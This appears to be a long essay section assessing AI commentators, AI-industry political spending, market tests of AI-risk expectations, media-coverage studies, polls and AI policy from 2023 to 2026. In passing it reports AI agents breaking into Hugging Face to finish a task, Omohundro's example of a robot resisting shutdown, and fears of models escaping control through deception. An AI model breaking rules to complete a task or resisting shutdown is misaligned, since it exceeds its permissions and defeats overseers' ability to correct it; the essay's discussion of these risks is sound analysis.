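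Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, promised that AI would give every child an "infinitely patient" tutor, speed up science and even make wars less bloody. He also offered a version of the tech panic thesis, writing that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet had each set off a moral panic and that AI was the latest. He conceded that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He relied for his history on the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old fears about technology. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who posted an annotated copy of the essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and if so, where those people were in the archive. A collection of false alarms can't be used to estimate how often warnings about technology turn out to be wrong.

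Andreessen discussed five risks. He dismissed four and accepted the last.

Andreessen called the fear that AI will kill everyone a category error. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code, that it "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. An alignment researcher would answer that the argument doesn't require AI to be alive or to have desires. A chess program takes pieces without wanting anything, and Omohundro's robot resists being switched off because that would stop it from reaching its objective. Jacobs, who doesn't think AI will kill everyone either, noticed that Andreessen had called AI "infinitely compassionate" a few pages earlier.

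Andreessen also asked what observation could prove the worriers wrong. That is a fair challenge, and nobody can run a safe experiment on extinction. But researchers can test the smaller claims the argument depends on. One is that capable systems will break rules to finish a task, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

Andreessen dismissed the fear that AI will ruin society. He thought "alignment" had become a cover for policing speech. He argued that social media companies had begun by banning things nearly everyone condemns, and that governments and activists had then demanded more and more restrictions. He had watched this closely as a board member of Meta, Facebook's parent company. He was right that someone has to choose a chatbot's values and that the choice is political. But getting a chatbot to follow the chosen values is still a technical problem. Even a company that wanted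 a chatbot with no speech rules would need it to behave as intended, and Microsoft had not intended Sydney's behavior. Andreessen expected AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", which is a strong reason to make sure that it works.

**AI will take all the jobs.** Andreessen called this the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. Machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire the workers who lost their jobs. The accountants in the previous section kept their jobs this way. Andreessen applied the same reasoning to an AI that could replace all human labour, but it fails in that case because new industries would have little reason to hire people if AI could do every task more cheaply. An alignment researcher would also worry that if such an economy went wrong, it would have no human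 workers who could correct it. Unemployment of 4.0% is consistent with Andreessen's optimism so far.

Andreessen answered the warning that AI will cause crippling inequality by arguing that owners get rich by selling to everybody, as Elon Musk did when he used the profits from an expensive sports car to make cheaper ones. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, many of them for free, so he has been right about access. But wide access to a product doesn't give people control of the best systems. OpenAI kept the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture for its own use.

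**Bad people will do bad things with AI.** He agreed with this one, but thought that existing laws already covered the crimes and that governments should use AI for defence. The reply is that punishment would come too late if a terrorist released engineered viruses, as Noah Smith fears. Defenders would also have to make a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people, while the attacker would only need to start an outbreak.

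Like Cowen, Andreessen feared China most, and he proposed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy: "We win, they lose." Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race shows why alignment researchers find this alarming. In the model, the more teams hate to see a rival win, the more safety work they skip to stay ahead.

### Baptists, bootleggers and brewers

Before he discussed the risks, Andreessen sorted the people who warned about them into two groups, using an old idea from economics. When America banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists truly believe in the danger, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from new competitors. He added that anyone who is paid a salary or grant to spread alarm is "probably a Bootlegger".

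As an example of how this goes wrong, he cited the law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to restrain banks that were too big to fail. The same banks then grew larger. He also admitted that questioning people's motives does not answer their arguments.

The analogy leaves out the brewers, who had spent heavily to prevent Prohibition because it would ruin their business. Andreessen's firm is in their position. It makes money by backing young companies, and his essay asked that start-ups and freely available models face no regulatory barriers. The firm led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI in March 2023, and in June he praised the benefits of an "empathetic AI friend". Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* opens with the interviewer's remark that venture capitalists find it hard not to "talk one's book", or promote whatever they own.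 Andreessen didn't hide his interest, and closed the essay by saying that his firm was thrilled to back AI's builders, but he never applied his own test to the firm.

Marc Andreessen divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe it is needed, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from it. Hogarth fits neither group well. He was sincere, but the rules he wanted would have shut down work at a company whose shares he owned.

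### Andreessen's firm enters politics

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new network with $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI, according to Fortune (2025). The network is made up of super PACs, American committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) found that all $25 million the main committee raised in the first quarter came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.

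AI leaders copied the cryptocurrency industry's approach to getting allies elected, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which Andreessen's firm had also funded, claimed a 91% win rate in 2024. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that such high rates came largely from backing favourites. In 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 close races.

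AI companies did not all pay for the same side. Anthropic helped to fund a rival network, Public First, which wants binding safety rules, and a third group of committees set out to make the industry's money an embarrassment to anyone who took it. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, compared how they did in November:

| Network | Where the money came from | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|
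| Leading the Future | Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and the Brockmans, $25 million each | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the linked non-profit | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All 10 candidates they opposed lost |

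Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counted only one of Leading the Future's races as competitive, the contest for a Senate seat in South Carolina, which the network lost. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the network spent $4.8 million there on the Republican, Darline Graham, whom the winner had nicknamed "Data Center Darline".

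Its one notable success came in a Democratic primary in New York in June, when it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Bores lost even though Public First spent about $15 million to support him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

This year's results are a poor test of what money can do, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and most Republicans in close races would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Gage gives the same caution about the perfect record in the last row of the table, since nine of those 10 candidates were Republicans. The industry's side was also outspent, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Still, the results don't suggest that the industry could buy goodwill. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the vote that the industry's committees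 were changing tactics because voters of both parties had turned on them, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is planning for 2028.

Andreessen could fairly call Anthropic a bootlegger, because it is a large company spending money to support rules that smaller rivals might struggle to follow. Its leaders may also believe what they say about the danger, and a $40 million donation is consistent with both self-interest and sincere belief.

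### Warren Buffett's atomic bomb

The investor Warren Buffett, then 92, gave a much vaguer warning. At the annual meeting of his company, Berkshire Hathaway, in May 2023, he said that AI worried him because nobody would be able to un-invent it. He compared it to the atomic bomb, which he said America had built for a very good reason.

Newspapers widely repeated Buffett's comparison of AI to the atomic bomb, but it is too vague to be proved right or wrong. He gave no date, no probability and no event to watch for, and people still disagree about whether the bomb itself made the world better or worse. His company, Berkshire, disclosed in November 2025 that it owned about $4.3 billion of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. That is weak evidence of his view, because a person can fear a technology and still expect it to be profitable.

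### A test that uses interest rates

In January 2023 three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, proposed using long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to infer what investors expect from AI. They argued that these rates would be high if investors expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, introduced the idea to a wider audience that month in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023).

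Suppose you have a spare dollar that you can either spend today or lend and spend next year. If you expect to be as well off next year as you are now, the dollar will do you about as much good then, and a little interest will persuade you to wait. If you expect to be 30% richer, an extra dollar will matter less to you next year. On a common assumption, its value falls in proportion to how much you already spend, so next year's dollar is worth only 1/1.3, or about 77 cents, to you now. You will therefore lend only if you get at least 30% interest.

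Now suppose that your income won't change but there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead. You will get to spend the money only nine times in ten, so you need 1/0.9, or about 11% interest, to make up for it. With growth *g* and a chance of death *d*, the lowest rate *r* you would accept is given by

1 + *r* = (1 + *g*) / (1 − *d*).

If many people thought this way, few would lend and many would want to borrow, so interest rates would rise. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow et al., 2023) explains why share prices are a poorer guide than interest rates. Rapid growth would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing.

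Chow and colleagues checked the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. But the bonds have existed for only 20 or 30 years, and in that time none of the four countries grew at anything like 30% a year, the rate the three economists use to define transformative AI.

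Because real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in early 2023, the three economists concluded that either such AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

The test is better at ruling out certainty than at measuring a modest risk. The formula can be stretched over a 30-year loan, assuming that incomes would otherwise stay flat:

| What lenders expect within 30 years | Extra interest per year |
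|---|---|
| A 10% chance of extinction | 0.35 percentage points |
| A 10% chance of ten years of 30% growth | 0.32 points |
| A 50% chance of extinction | 2.3 points |
| Ten years of 30% growth, for certain | 9.1 points |

Even if every lender had believed the 10% figure that Klein, Harris and Raskin quoted, the interest rate would have risen by about a third of a percentage point. An ordinary change in government borrowing could hide a rise that small. Real yields on 30-year US Treasury bonds rose by about one percentage point between early 2023 and mid-2025. If AI explained the whole increase, lenders would be putting the chance of extinction or explosive growth at about one in four, but the US government was also borrowing heavily.

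Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI produces things that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for dementia, people might want more money later and save more now. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), however, models households that compete to own as much as possible before transformative AI arrives, and finds that interest rates still rise well before any breakthrough. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that investors expect nothing unusual, and no evidence that they are right.

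### Cowen's challenge and an answer

In 2026 Cowen asked people worried about AI for predictions that others could invest on. Yglesias, a political commentator, doubted that Cowen would like the answer, because people who fear AI had given Yglesias mostly optimistic investment tips. They had told him to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, which paid off. Some had suggested he take a job at Anthropic to get shares, and he wished he had listened. Others recommended call options on the whole stock market at prices well above its level at the time, which pay out only if the market rises a great deal.

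Yglesias explained that worriers expect AI to become enormously powerful and then see some chance that it kills everyone. Investors can profit only from the first prediction, since nobody could collect on the second, so worried and enthusiastic investors buy the same things. He found it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view wasn't easier to tell apart from optimism, but he also blamed optimists for calling people "doomers" and then wondering why they didn't act as if they were doomed.

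Caplan's second end-of-the-world bet comes closest to an investment based on expecting doom. Caplan paid first, so Colburn has in effect taken a loan at a real interest rate of around 20% a year, far above bond market rates. Borrowing at that rate makes sense only for someone who expects not to have to repay the loan or who badly needs the money now.

### The bubble question

Yglesias pointed out that for an investor, the real opposite of the worriers is someone who thinks "it's all a bubble". David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, had raised that possibility in September 2023 in the essay "AI's $200B Question".

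Cahn started from Nvidia's sales of AI chips, then about $50 billion a year. Buildings, electricity and other data centre costs roughly double that to $100 billion. The businesses using the computing power need to keep about half of what they charge, so their customers must eventually pay $200 billion for each year's worth of chips. Even Cahn's generous estimate of likely revenue fell about $125 billion short. When he repeated the calculation in June 2024, the required revenue had risen to $600 billion.

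The figure would be much larger now. American AI hardware investment has risen by $697 billion since 2022. Even if that already includes the buildings, Cahn's last step doubles it to about $1.4 trillion, roughly twice Walmart's annual sales. Customers would pay this over the several years that the equipment lasts, but each year's new investment adds to the amount. They might well pay it if AI does a large share of office work, but almost certainly won't if growth turns out as Acemoglu expects.

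Cahn gave no date for a crash, so his warning cannot yet be judged. He was not hostile to AI. Sequoia owned a stake in OpenAI, and Cahn argued that if companies built too many data centres, computing would become cheap and start-ups would benefit. Sequoia, which invests in start-ups, could therefore profit from the bubble he described.

Anthropic's share offering on 19 November 2026 was the largest on record. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. It fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45% above the offering price, *Fortune* reported. These figures imply that Anthropic sold only about 5% of itself, so trading in a small fraction of its shares sets the price of the whole company. The offering shows that investors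 are willing to pay for future revenue, but not whether that revenue will come, which was Cahn's question.

Politics also affects these prices. Technology shares fell sharply after the midterms because investors feared that Democrats would slow the building of data centres, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). A reader asked Yglesias whether this gives governments a reason never to slow AI down, since a slowdown might burst the bubble and bring down the economy. Yglesias thought it didn't. The workers, money and electricity that now go into data centres would go into something else, so the loss would be smaller than simply subtracting AI investment from the economy suggests.

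A crash might even suit Hogarth, who wrote in 2023 that money was driving the AI race. That spring, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, he promised not to invest any more of his own money in it. At the close of its first day of trading, the company was worth more than 400 times as much, though an early investor would have made a smaller multiple because Anthropic has issued new shares since 2023. Anyone who kept Hogarth's promise gave up a very large profit, which is better evidence of sincerity than any of the investors' essays.

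## Effects on news coverage, public opinion and law

Ian Hogarth went from writing an essay about AI to chairing a government taskforce in about two months. No other outside commentator's influence is as easy to trace. For the rest, the evidence comes from large collections of news articles and tweets, polls, and the documents governments signed. All of this evidence is limited because millions of people were using ChatGPT while reading about it, which makes the effects of the commentary hard to separate from those of using the product.

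### Six times as many articles

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch by 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. After removing duplicates, they had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 before the launch to 842 after it. Some sites had published little about AI before the launch. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles, for example, date from the first six months.

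To see whether the tone had changed, the researchers used software that labels a sentence's semantic frame, the kind of situation it describes. In "artists warn against AI images", the word "warn" marks a Warning frame, with the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. Frames record who is doing what, which a count of positive and negative words would miss. After the launch, the Warning frame became up to three times as common relative to other frames. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

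Most of the extra alarm came from the extra articles. The two sets of figures together give

132 × 0.377 ≈ 50 articles a month with some language of danger before the launch, and

842 × 0.448 ≈ 377 a month after it.

The number of alarming articles about AI rose by a factor of about seven and a half. Growth in coverage accounts for a factor of 6.4, and the change in tone for only 1.2. A regular reader would have seen far more alarming articles even if the tone had not changed.

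Two people then read 400 sentences that the software had linked to danger, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, a defence against it, or neither. One reader saw AI as the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. The share roughly doubled, but it was measured only among sentences that already mentioned some danger. Much of the increase came from particular abuses, such as convincing scam emails and cheating in exams. The rest came from broad or unspecified threats, such as unnamed "AI risks", and the share of these sentences also roughly doubled.

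The 18 sites are all free to read, so *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* are missing. The study therefore includes other sites' stories about the columns by Roose and Klein and the essays by Chomsky and Harari, but not the originals. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth. The collection stops on 31 May 2023, the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction.

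Extinction was a small part of news coverage of AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 articles describing some harm from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51% dealt with harm to society, such as lost jobs or manipulated elections, and 33% with legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7% dealt with existential risk. Right-leaning outlets raised it more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%. A language model did most of the sorting and made mistakes, and the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, but these problems are very unlikely to have hidden a large number of articles about extinction.

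### How Twitter soured without a change of heart

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million people posted between its launch and 1 February 2023. A language model labelled each tweet as positive, neutral or negative. Overall, 31% were positive and 51% neutral, but the discussion grew more critical over time.

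The researchers found that opinion of ChatGPT became less favourable mainly because new people joined the discussion, rather than because early users tried it and came to dislike it. People in jobs that involve programming joined early, and people in mathematical jobs tended to be positive. People who write for a living joined later and liked ChatGPT less. On 10 December, for example, one user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and writers, editors and art directors replied angrily.

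For example, suppose 1,000 early users discuss ChatGPT in December and 10% of them criticise it. In January they are still discussing it and their opinions haven't changed, but 1,000 newcomers have joined them, 40% of whom are critical.

| | Critics in December | Critics in January |
|---|---|---|
| Early users | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Newcomers | none yet | 400 of 1,000 |
| Everyone | 10% | 25% |

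The critical share has more than doubled, though nobody has changed their mind. A columnist who watched Twitter that January and reported that the public was turning against ChatGPT would have mistaken the arrival of outside commentators like the columnist for a change in public opinion.

### What Americans told pollsters

A good poll avoids this problem because each sample represents the whole population. Pew Research Center (2026) has been asking American adults since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. They can say they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The last column of the table, on adults under 30, comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

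| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

Nearly all of the overall rise happened between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and the following August. Those were the months of Sydney, the pause letter and the ten per cent figure, but ordinary people also first used a chatbot then, so it is impossible to tell from the poll how much each contributed.

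Young people's worry about AI seems to owe more to their own job prospects than to anything columnists told them in 2023. Their concern rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, mostly at a time when hardly anyone was writing about extinction. Over the same two years, the share of them who thought AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73%. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a similar change among adults in general, with the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rising from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

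In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". 46% were very or somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. The figure was 43% that November, according to YouGov (2023), and had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. It began to rise again in YouGov's polls during 2025.

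The subject has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the 2026 figures at 61% and 44%.

In October 2025, 53% of American adults told a Yahoo News/YouGov survey that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). About eight months later, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. It is much more likely that people respond differently to "destroy humanity" and "go extinct", or that voters differ from other adults, than that the share of worried people halved in eight months.

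In Jain's poll, voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than voters in general to name it as one of their two most important issues. About 2% of all voters thought extinction likely and named AI, while 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name it. So about 7% of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with 6% of all voters. Perhaps they don't mean "likely" in the way they would if they were talking about a flood, or perhaps they can't think of anything a politician could do about it.

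### The tech panic thesis

In the spring of 2023 the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, published *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, in which Grady and Castro explained the alarm about AI as part of a four-stage cycle. At first, few people know about a new technology, and fears are low. Then campaigners, threatened industries and journalists raise the alarm, and politicians repeat it. Fear peaks and begins to fall as the public uses the technology and finds it harmless. In the end everyone moves on, and the campaigners turn to the next invention.

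Grady and Castro's history of earlier panics includes a German physician who blamed jazz for tooth decay in 1927. It also includes Herbert Samuel, who blamed the cinema for juvenile crime in 1916, when he was Britain's home secretary, but by 1932 was telling Parliament that it prevented more crime than it caused. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage of the panic cycle, citing Marche's headline about the college essay among other examples. They advised governments to make no laws aimed at the technology until the cycle had finished.

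They added that alarm attracts donations, and noted that Yudkowsky's institute had received nearly $15 million between 2016 and 2020 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt took this argument much further in a Techdirt article, "2023: The Year Of AI Panic". Weiss-Blatt calculated that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time, had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk since 2014. None of that sum had gone to present problems such as privacy or lost jobs. These donors had provided over 90% of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement. Elon Musk had provided nearly 90% of the funding for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. On this account, the alarm was a campaign that misled newspapers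 and ministers.

The cycle implies that people calm down as they get used to a technology, and for about two years they did. YouGov's measure of extinction worry fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, and Roose complained that chatbots had become boring. Later evidence fits the theory poorly. ChatGPT has twelve times as many weekly users as in November 2023, yet worry about extinction has come back. Pew's measure of general concern slipped only from 52% to 50% before returning to 52%, and among under-30s, most of whom use chatbots, it has risen by 13 points since 2023.

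A defender could answer that the cycle has no fixed length, and that the panic over novels lasted most of the nineteenth century. That would defend the theory but weaken the advice, because if the second stage can last for decades, waiting for it to end could mean having no laws about generative AI for decades.

The choice of examples is also a problem. Grady and Castro compared AI with books, recorded sound and film, which were all ways of making and selling entertainment, and the fears about them were mostly false. In 1925 public health experts, including the physician Alice Hamilton, correctly warned that lead in petrol would poison people. Alan Jacobs had found correct warnings like this missing from Andreessen's history of panics. Starting from leaded petrol gives a very different base rate for false alarms than starting from entertainment.

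Weiss-Blatt's charge about funding is partly right. Donors paid for the organisations behind both letters, and without the money there might well have been no letters. But pointing to the money doesn't answer the argument, as even Andreessen conceded. The money also doesn't explain the most influential pieces. Weiss-Blatt dates the turning point of the year to the story about Sydney by Roose, a newspaper reporter who was trying out a search engine. The other side has since found donors too. The network that Andreessen's firm backs raised more than $140 million in about its first eight months, more than a quarter of the total Weiss-Blatt counted across nine years.

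Others instead blame technology leaders for the alarm. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined company websites, public statements by well-known technology figures and articles in *The New York Times*, and concluded that technology leaders and the press had together created the excitement about chatbots. Bareis argues that talk of apocalypse was part of the sales pitch because it made the product seem important. Both accounts assume that the press strongly influenced its readers.

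Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption while the supposed panic was under way. For *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, they analysed 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and surveyed the same panel of Dutch adults several times over those months. Newspaper coverage of ChatGPT rose and then fell, and the share of negative sentences about it declined. The panel came to expect its effects on society to be smaller and slightly more positive.

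People did learn of ChatGPT from the news. Among those who hadn't heard of it, the researchers' model predicts that 54% of people who saw a lot of coverage would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those who saw little. But people who read more negative coverage did not become detectably more negative about ChatGPT. This counts against both the panic thesis and the idea that columnists changed minds. However, the study asked about ChatGPT, not about AI in general or extinction, and its Dutch respondents may not be typical.

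### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Gebru, Bender and many other AI ethics critics complained that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various dangers.

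Reading the extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not make them care less about present harms, and in the first experiment they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms.

In the second experiment, however, readers of the extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

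*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, welcomed the finding and noted that Hoes had announced it as a preference for current threats over "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was clearly not in favour of the result.

However, reading five headlines once is much less exposure than a year of news. The critics also worried about how legislators spend their time and where research money goes, and readers' ratings don't measure either. Weiss-Blatt's figures on donations support the critics more strongly than the experiments count against them.

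### A hearing, an order and a summit

Altman, the head of OpenAI, did more than any columnist to shape the US Senate's hearing of 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, began by playing a clone of his own voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. Altman then asked Congress to set up an agency to license the most powerful models. Blumenthal reminded him that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman had written the line in 2015 and was referring to human extinction.

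Blumenthal also said that Congress had failed to act on social media in time and must not repeat the mistake with AI. Harris and Raskin had made the same comparison in their talk in Washington a few weeks earlier. They may have helped spread the comparison there, but senators had been holding hearings on social media for years and could have thought of it themselves.

In June President Biden met a group of AI specialists and campaigners in San Francisco, including Harris and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher known for exposing bias in face recognition. In July seven companies, OpenAI among them, promised the government they would test their systems before release. Biden also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is an AI that nobody can control. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said it gave him more to worry about.

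President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 drew on all of this. It required companies to report to the government on any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which gave officials the kind of measurable threshold that Mitchell had found missing from the pause letter. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could escape human control through deception, a worry expressed in almost the same words that alignment researchers used. But most of the order dealt with the ethics critics' subjects of fraud, discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers, and it included no call for a pause. Congress had passed no comparable law when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

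On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed six days later, and on 7 June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. By then, as *Big bang, low bar* puts it, the question had reached "tables in the White House and 10 Downing Street". In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement to the European Parliament. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, among them the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including through loss of control.

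The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, well before the alarm. ChatGPT and the fuss around it led members of the European Parliament to add rules for generative AI, which annoyed Grady and Castro. Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot in March 2023 because of how OpenAI handled personal data, not because of fears of extinction.

Researchers who counted the speakers found the same people. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, classified 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, business people 15 and politicians 14. Ryazanov and colleagues also found that after ChatGPT's launch, articles quoted people more often and mentioned leaders more often, mostly company heads and politicians.

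Outside commentators played a smaller and mostly indirect part in the law. Bruinsma and colleagues name Klein and Harari as the writers who told the public that many experts feared for humanity's future. Without them, ministers would have been acting on a fear that few voters had heard of. But the reporting threshold, the safety tests and the language about control came from researchers and companies. Hogarth is the exception, since he ran the British taskforce.

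### From the quiet years to the autumn of 2026

The subject lost its urgency after the Bletchley summit. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 left the word "safety" out of its name, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

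The alarm returned on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. By 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had quoted Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen as saying, "We need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place". *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu in The Express Tribune, linked the poll to warnings from industry figures.

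More polls followed within weeks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies, though people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* described a public that wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, which is roughly what the pause letter had requested. Most voters also told Reuters and Ipsos that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). These polls used different questions from YouGov's, so they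 can't be added to its series to measure how much worry has grown.

The two alarms had different leaders. In January 2023, worried people inside the AI labs telephoned Harris and Raskin, who took their message to the public. In 2026, Coxon and Hubinger spoke under their own names, and journalists only had to report what they said. Coxon and Hubinger could also point to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. The 2023 alarm was about systems that nobody had built yet, and it relied on writers such as Klein to help people imagine them.

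Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that decided people's votes in the November midterm elections, at 1%. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over building them. The two results are compatible, because someone choosing a senator considers prices and many other issues, while someone voting on a data centre has only that to decide. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, found distrust of big technology companies among supporters of both parties.

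Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in *Newsweek* that AI executives had added to these anxieties with their own warnings about jobs. Andrew Mamo, who had advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard little from the voters he met about anything specific AI had done. They felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control".
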